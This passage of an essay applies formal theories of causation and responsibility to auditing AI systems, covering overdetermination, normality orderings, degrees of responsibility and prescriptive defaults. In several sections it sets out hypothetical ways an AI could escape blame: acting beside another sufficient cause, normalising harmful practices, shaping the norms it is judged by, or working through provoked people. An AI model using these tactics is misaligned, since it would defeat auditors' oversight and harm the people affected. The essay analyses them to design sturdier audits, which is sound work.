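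Holding an AI less responsible for harm that another person freely chooses to do is sensible when the AI mostly answers questions. The user starts the chain of events, for a purpose the AI usually can't know. If Claude treated everything a user might do with an answer as its own act, it could hardly explain how a lock works. Reducing the AI's responsibility is harder to justify when the AI starts the chain and the other person's free action serves the AI's purpose.

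The same chapter partly allows for this. It generally holds behaviour that nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour that an operator or user requested. If the man had asked Claude what his neighbour had been saying about him, Claude would be treated more leniently both because he requested the answer and because the damage came through his own free action. If Claude had contacted him on its own initiative, it would still get leniency for his free action but would have to meet the stricter standard for unrequested behaviour. Because the chapter applies that standard only "generally", which factor should weigh more is a matter of judgment. The test for intention could help. If Claude would have stayed silent had the damage been certain to happen anyway, it was using the man, and his freedom to refuse is a poor reason for leniency.

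A developer might also want to discount help that a user could easily have found elsewhere. For information, this is reasonable in terms of total harm, because if the man could have looked up how to disable a car, telling him makes little difference to whether he does it. But the message about his neighbour gave him a motive, which he would not have found by looking up how cars work. An auditor who applied the discount would therefore need to ask whether, without the AI, the man would have wanted to damage the car as well as known how.

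## What happens when several causes would each have been enough?

If a user could easily have looked up how to disable a car, telling him seems to do little harm, because the damage would probably have happened anyway. This excuse covers two different situations. In preemption, one cause does the damage, and a backup that would otherwise have done it never acts. In overdetermination, two or more causes act together, and each would have been enough. The excuse works in both situations under the but-for test. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, it fails in preemption but still clears each agent individually in overdetermination. By that definition, an agent trying to avoid being judged a cause does better acting alongside another sufficient cause than acting just ahead of one.

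### A backup that never acts

Beckers and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. By the but-for test, the heart attack did him no harm, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway, but hardly anyone would accept that.

They solve this by putting the manner of death into the model. Let S be 1 if the heart attack kills Batman, and let K be 1 if the cannonball hits him while his heart is still beating. He dies if either is 1. K is 0 because he was already dead when the cannonball hit him. Under AC2, we can hold K at 0 while removing the heart attack, and then Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default utility d is the utility of being alive, H1 and H2 both hold and the heart attack harmed him. The harm is also strict, because the alternative would not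 have left him worse off.

They apply the same reasoning to a military drone. One camp holds refugees, and another nearby holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell which camp is which, and it bombs the refugees' camp. The refugees would have died either way, but the drone killed them before the rebels could, so it harmed them.

A court may reduce the damages because of a backup cause and still hold the defendant liable. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge and grabbed a live wire, which electrocuted him. The court thought the power company could be liable, but that the value of the life he lost depended on what the fall would have done to him.

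The normality ordering usually leads to the same result as AC2. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have poisoned it if he had not. The witness is a world where neither poisons it. That world is more normal than the actual one, so the assassin is a cause of the death.

This works partly because backup assassins are abnormal too. Suppose instead that an AI wrongly deletes a customer's files a moment before a routine clean-up program would have deleted them. In the witness, the AI leaves the files alone, but the clean-up program is missing or fails to run. The AI's behavior is more typical in that world than in the actual one, but the program's is less typical. Unless the judge has a special reason to rank the two worlds, they are incomparable, so the AI's deletion is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock do not discuss such a case, but this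 verdict follows from their rules for comparing worlds. A backup that everyone expects to act can therefore keep an agent from being counted as a cause, while a criminal backup cannot.

### Two flags on one application

Now suppose that a lender rejects a loan application if either of two AI screening systems flags it. Let C be 1 if the first system flags it and A be 1 if the second does. The application is sound, but both systems flag it at the same moment. The rejection is

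R = max(C, A).

Under the modified definition, we can test whether the first system's flag caused the rejection by removing that flag and holding other facts as they actually were. The second system did flag the application, so it is still rejected. The same happens if we remove only the second system's flag. The outcome changes only if we remove both, so the cause is the pair of flags, and each flag is only part of a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* reaches the same result for a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match start together.

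H2 requires an act to be a cause, so neither system's flag meets it when considered individually. If approval has utility 1, rejection has utility 0 and the applicant was due approval, each flag does a harm of 0, but the two together do a harm of 1. Calculating both direct and total harm was enough to catch the thief in the earlier example, but it does not help here. Removing one flag changes nothing on any causal path, so both measures are 0 for each system.

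Another of Halpern's examples shows how amounts matter. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause alone, but the two together are. If it takes 80, only company A is a cause, because the fish would have died without B's pollutant but not without A's. Halpern is unsure about the right answer in this last case and notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor.

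Suppose that, in the example, 80 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish and each company dumps 60. Both companies are causes of the deaths, but if each dumps 80 instead, neither is. A company cannot clear itself by dumping more, because its extra pollutant clears only the other company. But two companies can clear each other if both dump more, and AI systems that act together can do the same.

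### What the auditor puts in the model

These verdicts depend on which facts the causal model includes. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, but the model has only three variables, for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the broken bottle. The case then looks the same as the loan example, and neither throw alone is a cause. If variables for whose rock hit the bottle are added, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. An auditor with no record of the order of events may therefore mistake preemption for overdetermination and clear an agent that did the damage.

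Extra detail in a model can also turn each of two simultaneous acts into a cause. Suppose the lender's records distinguish three routes to rejection: only the first system flagged the application, only the second did, or both did. In fact, both did. If we hold "only the second did" at its actual value, 0, and remove the first system's flag, none of the three routes leads to rejection, so the first flag is a cause. By the same argument, so is the second. Halpern regards this as a feature. If someone has put the routes in the model, then presumably it matters which one the rejection took, and each flag was needed for that route.

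This reply is harder to accept if the records contain only one of the routes. Suppose they show only whether the second system acted alone. The first system's flag is then a cause of the rejection, and the second's is not even part of a cause, although both systems did the same thing. Halpern accepts this result too, because he takes anyone who uses such a model to be interested only in the first system. But whoever designs the records then has a good deal of influence over the verdict.

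The auditor could also treat the second flag as background rather than as a possible cause. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains, only variables whose values the model determines can be causes, while background facts are taken as given. If the second flag is taken as given, the application fails whatever the first system does, so the first flag is neither a cause nor part of one. An AI's developer would therefore have an interest in describing the other system's behaviour as background.

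### Adding a normality ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock use the 2005 version of the definition, which also lets a judge imagine that the second system did not flag the application. In that case, the rejection depends on the first flag. So without a normality ordering, each flag counts as a cause.

With the ordering, the verdict depends on whether the other act was normal. The next two cases apply Halpern and Hitchcock's rules but are not their own examples. Suppose first that both systems broke the lender's guidelines. The witness for each flag is the world where neither system flags the application. That world is more normal than the actual one, so both flags are causes, and because they share a witness, neither is a better cause than the other.

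Now suppose the second system was following the guidelines, which require it to flag anyone who has recently moved house. Both flags have the same witness, the world where neither system flags the application. In that world, the first system behaves more typically than it does in the actual world, but the second behaves less typically. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so neither flag is a cause.

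The loan case has the same structure as the example of the assassin who leaves out the poison and the bodyguard who adds the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that neither man caused the victim to survive, and Halpern suggests that an event everyone expected may not need a cause. This is only half convincing for the loan. We might agree that the first system's mistake did not cause a rejection that the guidelines required anyway, but it is odd to say that the flag the guidelines required did not cause it.

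Halpern also notes that the normality condition applies unchanged to the modified definition. The pair of flags then needs the same witness, so even the pair is no longer a cause, and nothing in the model counts as a cause of the applicant losing the loan.

### Dividing responsibility

A graded measure avoids the jump from full cause to no cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

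1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has responsibility 0. They use the earliest version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which each flag is a cause. For the first flag to matter, the second would have to disappear, so k is 1 and each system has a responsibility of 1/2.

If n systems flag the application and each flag would be enough, the other n − 1 flags would have to be removed before any one flag could decide the outcome, so each system has a responsibility of 1/n. This formula holds only when each cause is sufficient alone. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide it, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6 rather than 1/11. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a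 responsibility of 1. Degrees of responsibility are therefore not shares of a fixed total, although they add up to 1 in the loan example.

Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the same number to measure fault tolerance. If each of three components would be enough to make a system work, each has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. Engineers want these numbers to be low. But when the outcome is harmful, the same redundancy makes the harm harder to prevent and leaves each component with less responsibility for it. If each of 100 screening systems would have been enough to cause the harm, each has a responsibility of 0.01, and an auditor who ignored any responsibility below 0.05 would clear them all.

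They also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks they are all equally likely to have it, each has a blame of 1/10.

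In the loan example, suppose the first system thinks there is an even chance that the second will flag the application. Its blame is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 0.75. If it checks beforehand and learns that the second will certainly flag it, its blame drops to 0.5. The check makes the system less to blame on this measure, which is the wrong result if the system was looking for an excuse. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions, so a judge has to consider those separately.

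### When abnormal acts seem less causal

People's judgments in these cases do not follow the normality ordering. When either of two acts would have been enough and both happened, neither was necessary and each was sufficient. On the measure of causal strength from Icard and colleagues, an act C therefore fails the check whenever people imagine it not happening and passes whenever they imagine it happening. This gives

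strength = P(C).

An abnormal act has a low P(C), so people should see it as less of a cause than a normal act. Icard and colleagues call this abnormal deflation and know of no earlier work that predicted it. The opposite happens when an outcome needs both acts.

They tested the prediction in two experiments, each with four stories. The stories in the first experiment were about Billy and Suzy. In one, both enter a room and set off a motion detector. In some versions one person is enough to set it off, and in others it takes two. Suzy always behaves normally, while Billy either does what he is supposed to do or breaks a rule. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether Billy caused the outcome. The second experiment used new stories, in which the event participants rated was either likely or unlikely.

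| What made the act abnormal | Participants | Either act enough: normal | Either act enough: abnormal | Both acts needed: normal | Both acts needed: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | 426 | 4.18 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Low probability | 370 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 4.58 | 5.58 |

Breaking a rule made Billy seem less of a cause when Suzy's act would have been enough without his, and improbability had the same effect in the second experiment. Both drops were statistically significant but modest, at 0.93 and 0.78 points, and neither differed significantly between stories. The second result deserves a little more caution because the researchers excluded 110 of their 480 recruits for failing questions about the story.

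The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that people call someone a cause because they blame that person, since here the person who behaved worse got the lower rating. It also limits what an agent gains from deflation, because someone who thinks Billy did not cause the detector to go off may still think he deserves punishment for being in the room.

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* replicates abnormal deflation for improbable events. Participants read about a player who draws a ball from each of two boxes. The researchers varied the chance of drawing a winning ball from each box from 10 to 100 per cent. When either ball was enough to win, participants rated a draw as less of a cause the less likely it had been.

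In the same experiments, a draw also seemed more of a cause when the other winning draw had been unlikely, which the formula does not predict. (The paper's summary table states this effect backwards, as it does the ordinary supersession effect.) The effect was weak and came mostly from cases where the other draw was certain to win. Still, it suggests that in overdetermination, unlike in supersession, another agent's wrongdoing would not make the AI seem less of a cause and might make it seem slightly more of one.

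### Moves that work against each other

The next table compares the two ways of judging the first screening system. As before, a normal act has P = 0.9 and an abnormal one P = 0.1.

| First system's flag | Second system's flag | Is the first flag a cause under the normality ordering? | Causal strength of the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Yes | 0.1 |
| Abnormal | Normal | No | 0.1 |
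| Normal | Abnormal | No | 0.9 |
| Normal | Normal | No | 0.9 |

The ordering makes the first flag a cause only in a case where people should hardly see it as one. Suppose an AI has spent years making unjustified flags seem normal. When the rejection needs both flags, this lowers the causal strength of its flag, as the previous section's figures showed. When either flag is enough, it raises the strength from 0.1 to 0.9. The AI would then look worse to a jury that judged as Icard and colleagues predict, but an auditing program based on the ordering would clear it.

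An AI that faced both judges would do best in the second row, where it acts abnormally alongside a normal act that would have been enough. This is troubling because the AI needs only something ordinary that would have done the same damage, and doesn't have to change a norm or find a wrongdoer. But the ratings suggest that the advantage with people is less than one point out of seven, so most of the protection comes from the formal rule.

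### Holding each agent to account

The simplest reply is to judge the acts together. Beckers and colleagues define harm for sets of acts as well as single ones, so their definition implies that the two flags together harmed the applicant. Ordinary thinking can also name both, since according to *Plural Causes*, people sometimes pick out more than one cause as especially important in a complex case.

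An auditor who tests acts one at a time will miss the pair, though, and larger groups can be hard to search. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, any eight of the winning voters could have changed the result by switching, so 24,310 sets of eight each count as a cause. Finding a set also doesn't determine how much responsibility each member should bear.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which can be applied to each act separately. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. The first system's flag and the lender's rule that one flag means rejection form such a set, and so do the second system's flag and the same rule. Each flag is therefore a cause, regardless of which flags are normal.

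The test can still separate a cause from a backup. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock credit to Wright, Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The poison would have been enough only if Victoria had lived longer, so Paula's act belongs to no sufficient set of actual conditions. Halpern gives a formal definition based on this test, under which a cause is always a single act. He also states conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and all the examples in Halpern and Pearl's work meet them.

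The NESS test can count too many things as causes. If it takes 80 kilograms of pollutant to kill the fish, company B's 60 kilograms and 20 of company A's form a sufficient set, provided we can count part of what A dumped. This makes B a cause, which is the desired legal result. But by the same reasoning, a person who empties a teaspoon of pollutant into the river is a cause too. The screening system that followed the guidelines also counts as a cause under the test, so someone still has to determine which causes involved wrongdoing.

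In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire from a locomotive merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property, which either fire alone would have destroyed. The Wisconsin court held the railway liable, but it reasoned that a person had probably started the other fire, and suggested that a large natural fire might have led to a different result. This matches the normality ordering, which counts an abnormal act as a cause when the other act is also abnormal, but not when the other is normal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, treats each sufficient act as a factual cause even if the others were innocent. Under that rule, an AI's act would still count as a cause even if an ordinary event would have done the same damage.

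Derek Parfit defended a moral version of this position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit grants that neither act by itself makes the victim worse off, but argues that each is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm him. He restricts the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this restriction, the group could include an innocent person such as the dancer Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if both killers and Astaire had acted differently. Condition AC3 in the modified definition excludes irrelevant factors in the same way.

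Critics can object that if one of the killers had held back, the victim would still have died, so it is hard to see what good his restraint would have done. But if everyone reasons this way, no one may have a reason to hold back. Suppose each of two screening systems gains 0.2 from flagging an application, perhaps because its developers reward caution, and loses 1 for every unit of harm an auditor attributes to it. If the auditor judges each act on its own, a system that expects the other to flag the application can flag it too and lose nothing. Both systems can keep doing this indefinitely.

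If the auditor multiplies the harm by each system's degree of responsibility, two systems lose 0.5 each and neither has a reason to flag a sound application. With six systems, the loss falls to about 0.17 each, and each system again has a reason to flag. If the auditor instead penalizes every system for the whole harm, none has a reason to flag, however many systems there are. This would be excessive as compensation, and courts that let a victim recover everything from any one wrongdoer do not let the victim collect twice. For training AI systems, the rule seems sensible because the penalties do not have to add up to the damage.

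### Copies as one agent

All of this assumes that the two screening systems are separate agents. If they are copies of one model, there may be a simpler answer. Let the variable π be 1 if the model's policy is to flag applications like this one, and 0 if not. Then

C = π, A = π, R = max(C, A).

Neither flag alone is a cause under the modified definition, but the policy is a but-for cause, because changing it removes both flags. If the applicant was due approval, the policy caused a harm of 1. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* includes a model with this structure, in which one event triggers two others, either of which would have been enough for the outcome. Halpern uses it against a rival definition that examines one causal path at a time and so does not count the original event as a cause.

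The same approach works for an AI that gives two subagents the same task, with its instruction in place of the policy. It also works when the copies do not always agree. If each of two copies independently flags the application half the time, the policy leads to rejection with a probability of 0.75. Under a policy of never flagging such applications, that probability would be 0, so the expected harm is 0.75. Adding more copies raises the policy's expected harm.

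What counts as one agent is not always clear. If two lenders give the same model different instructions, the shared choice may be the developer's and not the AI's. If two companies train different models on the same data, there may be no single choice that would have prevented both flags, in which case the auditor has to go back to judging the acts as a set.

Even if the copies are treated as one agent, their policy is not a but-for cause when an independent human reviewer would also have rejected the application, because the policy and the reviewer are each sufficient. Merging the copies can even lower the AI's responsibility. If nine copies and a human reviewer each flag the application, and any one flag is enough to reject it, the copies' combined responsibility is 9/10 when they are counted separately but 1/2 when they are counted as one agent.

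An auditor who assesses a whole policy also has to check for harm to particular people, which an average can hide. The hospital's policy in the earlier dispute may have been the best available overall, but the patient's family were asking what happened to one patient. For the loan, the auditor should ask whether this applicant would have been approved under a different policy, even if most applicants get better decisions under the existing one.

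## Would defaults based on what ought to be done resist these moves?

Setting defaults by prescriptive norms instead of statistical ones is attractive because a wrong remains a harm however common it becomes. The default utility d is then what a person ought to get, not what people usually get. The loan applicant whom two screening systems rejected had a sound application, so approval was due. That would still be true if lenders rejected most sound applications.

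In the tipping example, suppose that waiters ought to get 20 per cent because their wages are too low to live on without it. Then d stays at 0.2 while custom falls to 10 per cent, and the registered harm from an AI that always tips one point below custom is 0.66 over eleven bills instead of 0.11. The AI also loses its reason to push custom down. When its penalty depended on custom, one $10 tip allowed it to tip $17 afterwards without a penalty. If it instead pays a penalty of $1.50 for every dollar its tip falls short of $20, a $17 tip costs it $21.50 in total and a $20 tip costs it $20, whatever other diners leave. The normality ordering gives the same result, since a world with a full tip is still more normal than the actual one and the short tip is still a cause of the missed rent.

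People's causal judgments offer some support. In Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby's 2009 version of the pen story, professors always took pens and assistants never did, even though only the assistants were allowed to. Icard and colleagues report that participants still tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not.

### The tugs without radios

Courts have faced the same choice between custom and obligation. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs could have reached shelter in time if they had received radio warnings, but neither had a working receiver. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy for that reason, and Learned Hand (1932) upheld the finding for a federal appeals court in *The T. J. Hooper*.

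Only one towing company equipped its tugs with radios. The others relied on crew members' own sets. In the passage that Whitney reproduces for an economics course, Hand notes that an adequate set was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection. He accepts that reasonable care is usually common care, but says that common care is "never its measure", because a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device. He adds that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A 2000 decision collected in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* quotes this line in a dispute over temperature instructions missing from a trucker's paperwork.

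The line went further than the case required, because one company did carry radios, so the disregard wasn't universal. But Hand's method doesn't depend on what other tugs did. He compared a radio's cost with the protection it gave, and an AI cannot change that comparison by making carelessness common.

American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors, letting the profession's usual practice largely define the care a patient is due. In the dispute over the missed brain tumour, a default based on what the hospital ought to do might therefore depend on what hospitals usually do, which the AI may largely determine.

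### Duties for AI agents

*AUDITA*, the system for auditing teams of AI agents that Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen described in August 2026, avoids this problem by using a list of duties registered for each agent. After an accident, it works through four questions from negligence law: which duties applied to the agent, whether the agent breached any of them, whether its conduct made a difference to the outcome, and how bad the outcome was. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was part of a cause.

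The duties determine which omissions the system considers. The causal model includes a variable for a missing halt command if an agent had a duty to send it, and not otherwise. The missing command can then be a cause like any other event. In the flower example, the model would include the neighbour who promised to water the flowers but not the rest of the street. The calculation doesn't depend on how often agents neglect a duty, so widespread neglect can't excuse an omission.

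Du and Chen tested this on simulated accidents modelled on public records of people injured by robots. In one set of 74 accidents, a machine strikes a worker during maintenance because an agent failed to send the halt command, and every agent that did act followed the rules. AUDITA identified only the agent that should have sent the command as responsible. Language models asked to find the culprit picked an innocent agent in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the researchers listed the agent that failed to act among the candidates.

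Another test used a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. Several solvers worked on each problem, and an aggregator had a duty to combine their answers in a set way. In 138 of 145 failures, the solver and the aggregator were joint causes. (The paper gives the share as 95 to 98 per cent across three sets of problems, but its figure of 43 out of 47 for one set is 91 per cent.) Du and Chen scored each method by how far its division of responsibility was from the correct one. The error was 0.59 for a language model acting as judge and 0.17 for AUDITA. Without the duties, AUDITA's error rose to 0.41.

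That improvement is partly built in, because the "correct" answers also held an agent responsible only if it had breached a duty. A method that ignored duties was bound to do worse. The tests show that a program can apply a list of duties consistently, but not that the duties are the right ones. The choice of duties matters a lot, because when Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, findings of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

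They also prove that AUDITA never finds an agent culpable if it complied with all its duties. This protects innocent agents even when other agents try to frame them. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker made a blameless agent a genuine cause of the harm, and AUDITA never found that agent culpable. But an AI that does harm in a way nobody thought to forbid gets the same protection. Du and Chen accept a version of this limit. As long as compliant agents sometimes make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both clear all of them and catch every wrong output that causes harm.

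The system also handles only harms that occur at a definite moment, such as a collision. A slow decline in tips has no such moment, so the system doesn't cover much of what an AI could do by making a practice common.

### Omissions that nobody should have avoided

Counting an omission as a cause only if it breached a norm can also leave a gap in the middle of a causal chain. *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen 2022) illustrates this with a revolver that the shooter cocks by hand. A catch called the sear holds the hammer back, and pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The gun fires because the sear is no longer blocking the hammer. But a working sear is supposed to stop blocking the hammer when someone pulls the trigger, so the absence of blocking breaches no norm and would not count as a cause.

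The philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed a more careful rule, under which an absence is a cause if the missing thing would have been a normal way of preventing the outcome. Her rule gives the right answer for the hand-cocked revolver, because a sear normally keeps a cocked gun from firing. It fails for revolvers in which the trigger both cocks and releases the hammer. The sear in such a revolver could prevent the shot only by malfunctioning, but its absence still seems to be a link between the trigger and the shot.

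An auditor who traced harm one link at a time, counting only abnormal omissions, could therefore fail to connect a shot to the trigger pull when a safety device released exactly as designed. A fairly simple remedy is to link the two directly, because there would have been no shot without the pull, and to decide separately whether anyone should have pulled the trigger.

### Does what is common affect what seems right?

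A default based on what ought to be done resists a spreading practice only if the practice doesn't also change people's views of what ought to be done. Some evidence suggests that spreading practices do change those views.

Bear and Knobe (*Normality*, 2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. Each person estimated the average amount, the ideal amount or the normal amount. People put average viewing at four hours but normal viewing at around three, closer to what they considered ideal. For 70 per cent of the quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. The normal amount differed by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent difference in the average, and by about 0.33 per cent for each 1 per cent difference in the ideal.

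Suppose the average tip and the ideal tip both start at 20 per cent, and the average then falls to 10. Taken at face value, these figures imply a new normal tip of about 12 per cent. If an auditor then set d by asking people what was normal, a $10 tip on a $100 bill would count as a harm of 0.02 instead of 0.10. This is only an illustration, because Bear and Knobe compared different activities rather than following one over time.

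If the auditor asks what is right instead of what is normal, the answer may still drift. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard et al., 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common selfish and generous behaviour was. People judged both kinds as more moral when they were common. Lindström suggested in a Karolinska Institutet summary (2017) that this could explain why attitudes to matters such as public goods change over time.

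Other researchers have found similar results. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, told people how common various behaviours were and found that this changed their views of what people ought to do. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) found that people infer what is right from what is common and the reverse, and confuse the two in memory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries rated eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes. People tended to find a behaviour more justified if they thought it was more frequent. The survey can't show which belief came first, because people who cheat on taxes may prefer to believe that cheating is common.

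These findings are compatible with *Two types of typicality*, which found that a population's habits had no effect on who people thought had caused a problem but did not test what people thought anyone was due. The findings make it more likely that a common practice can lower d even when it doesn't change how far people see the agent as a cause.

People may be right to let custom affect what ought to be done. Someone who promises to tip "the usual amount", for example, is obliged to tip what people usually tip. Vaassen notes that McGrath counts local customs among the norms that make an omission a cause, as when a man shocks a synagogue by not wearing a yarmulke. Vaassen adds that one could just as well classify such customs as prescriptive. An auditor therefore needs to ask why the waiter is due 20 per cent. The fall in the customary tip makes no difference if the reason is his rent, but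 if the reason is that everyone else gets 20 per cent, the default was statistical all along.

### Norms that depend on the verdict

Some prescriptive norms are useless for settling what caused a harm because nobody can apply them until that is settled. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that in the pen story, the department's policy specified who could take pens. A judge can see that Professor Smith broke it without knowing whether he caused the receptionist's problem. If the policy had been "don't cause problems", the judge would have to decide what caused the problem before knowing whether Smith had broken it.

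In the tipping example, this problem can leave it unsettled whether the AI broke its rule. Suppose short tips have become usual and the AI's only rule is not to cause waiters to miss their rent. If we assume the AI broke the rule, then it ought to have left a full tip, so a world with a full tip is more normal than the actual one. The short tip was then a cause, and the AI did break the rule. If we assume the AI did not break the rule, only frequency is left to rank the two worlds, so the world with the full tip is less normal. The short tip was then not a cause, and the AI did not break the rule. Both verdicts are consistent, and the rule provides no reason to prefer either. "Do no harm" has the same defect if harm depends on a normality ordering that includes the rule.

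One way to avoid the circularity is to define the rule by conduct that an auditor can check without knowing the outcome. AUDITA requires this, since its duties can refer only to what an agent sent or failed to send and to the information it received. Another way is for the rule to use a simpler test of causation that involves no norms, such as the but-for test. The AI would then have to avoid any act that leaves a waiter unable to pay his rent when he otherwise could have. This rule isn't circular, but it is much too strict, since recommending a rival restaurant could break it. The developers would have to add exceptions for acceptable ways of leaving a waiter worse off, again described as conduct that an auditor could check in advance.

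### Who decides what a norm requires?

Even when a norm isn't circular, people may disagree about it. Icard and colleagues cite a study in which people with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia also reached opposing conclusions about what the people involved had caused. A default based on what ought to be done will inherit such disagreements, whereas people who disagree about how common something is can at least count how often it happens.

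Norms can also conflict, and Halpern and Hitchcock say that the context may then have to determine which one matters. Suppose that fairness requires a 20 per cent tip, but the company operating the AI has a policy of never tipping more than 10 per cent. A full tip would be fair but would break the policy. If the judge doesn't rank one norm above the other, the world with the full tip and the actual world are incomparable, and the AI's short tip is not a cause. A second rule can therefore clear an agent as effectively as a widespread practice, and one person can write such a rule quickly.

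An AI could exploit vague norms in a similar way. Somebody has to decide what "fair" or "reasonable" means, and past practice is an obvious place to look. Under American commercial law, for example, courts interpret contracts partly by how the parties have behaved and what is usual in their trade. An AI that negotiated and carried out most of the contracts in an industry would supply much of the evidence of its own obligations.

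An AI could also influence a norm more directly if people asked it to draft policies or advise on what they meant. The incentive would have the same form as the incentive to lower custom:

AI's advice → interpretation of the duty → penalty → utility

Changing a policy could be easier for the AI than changing a custom. To lower the customary tip, it had to handle a large share of all bills or have many imitators, but to change a policy it might have to persuade only one committee. The simplest protection is to keep the AI, and other copies of it, out of decisions about the standards that apply to it.

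### A standard that depends on other people's conduct

A written standard can also be designed to change with practice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new version of the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Under one clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause concerns AI developers, not the conduct of AI systems, but it is a clear case of a prescriptive norm whose content depends partly on what others do. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it.

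The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set four conditions for any adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI called this framework a living document, and its later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company will keep using and developing the earlier one.

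A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's system, strict safeguards on OpenAI's may burden its users heavily and protect hardly anyone. The public acknowledgement is also a safeguard, because it makes the standard hard to lower unnoticed.

If the condition about staying more protective means more protective than the rival, it prevents one kind of race. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. If OpenAI is at 10 and a rival releases a system at 6, OpenAI could drop to 7 but no further. The rival could not then use a similar clause to justify going below 6, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter than its own. But if the rival drops to 4 for other reasons, OpenAI could follow it to 5. OpenAI would be moving with its rival much as the tipping AI moved with custom, although the AI always stayed one point below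 custom and OpenAI would stay one point above its rival.

The condition about overall risk has a different weakness. Once a dangerous system is available, a second one may add little risk, just as a second flag adds nothing when one is enough to reject a loan application. Two developers could each correctly find that relaxing their own safeguards added little risk given what the other had done, even though together they had added a lot. Assessing each adjustment separately would not reveal this combined effect.

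An instruction for an AI system could easily have the same structure. "Take at least as much care as comparable systems do" is worded as a duty, but it lets the AI take less care whenever comparable systems take less, and some of those systems may be copies of it.

### How a prescriptive default helps an agent that works through others

A default based on what ought to be done still treats a wrong as abnormal after the wrong has become common. The default can therefore strengthen supersession, in which one agent's wrongdoing makes another agent seem less of a cause.

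Suppose an AI sends people permitted but inflammatory messages, and some recipients respond by vandalising their neighbours' cars, which has become common in the area. On a purely statistical view, the vandalism is normal, so people tracing the damage should look harder at the AI. On a prescriptive view, the vandalism is still wrong, so the vandals draw attention away from the AI.

We can compare the two views using Icard and colleagues' measure of causal strength. The table covers cases where the harm required both the AI's act and a person's. As before, P = 0.9 for a normal act and 0.1 for an abnormal one.

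| Situation | AI's strength, statistical norms | AI's strength, prescriptive norms |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's act is common but wrong | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| The AI's act is common but wrong | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Both acts are common but wrong | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Changing to prescriptive norms raises the AI's causal strength by 0.08 when the AI commits a common wrong, but lowers it by 0.72 when the AI behaves properly and someone else commits a common wrong. The real effects are probably much smaller, as they were in the experiments on supersession. The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of prescriptive norms, which is to keep d from falling.

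A norm against vandalism does not by itself restrain an agent that provokes vandals. In the last row, the AI also has a duty not to send messages that it can expect to provoke a crime, so its own act is wrong too, and its strength returns to 0.91. A prescriptive default can therefore deal with an agent that works through others, but only if the norms include duties about what other people are likely to do.

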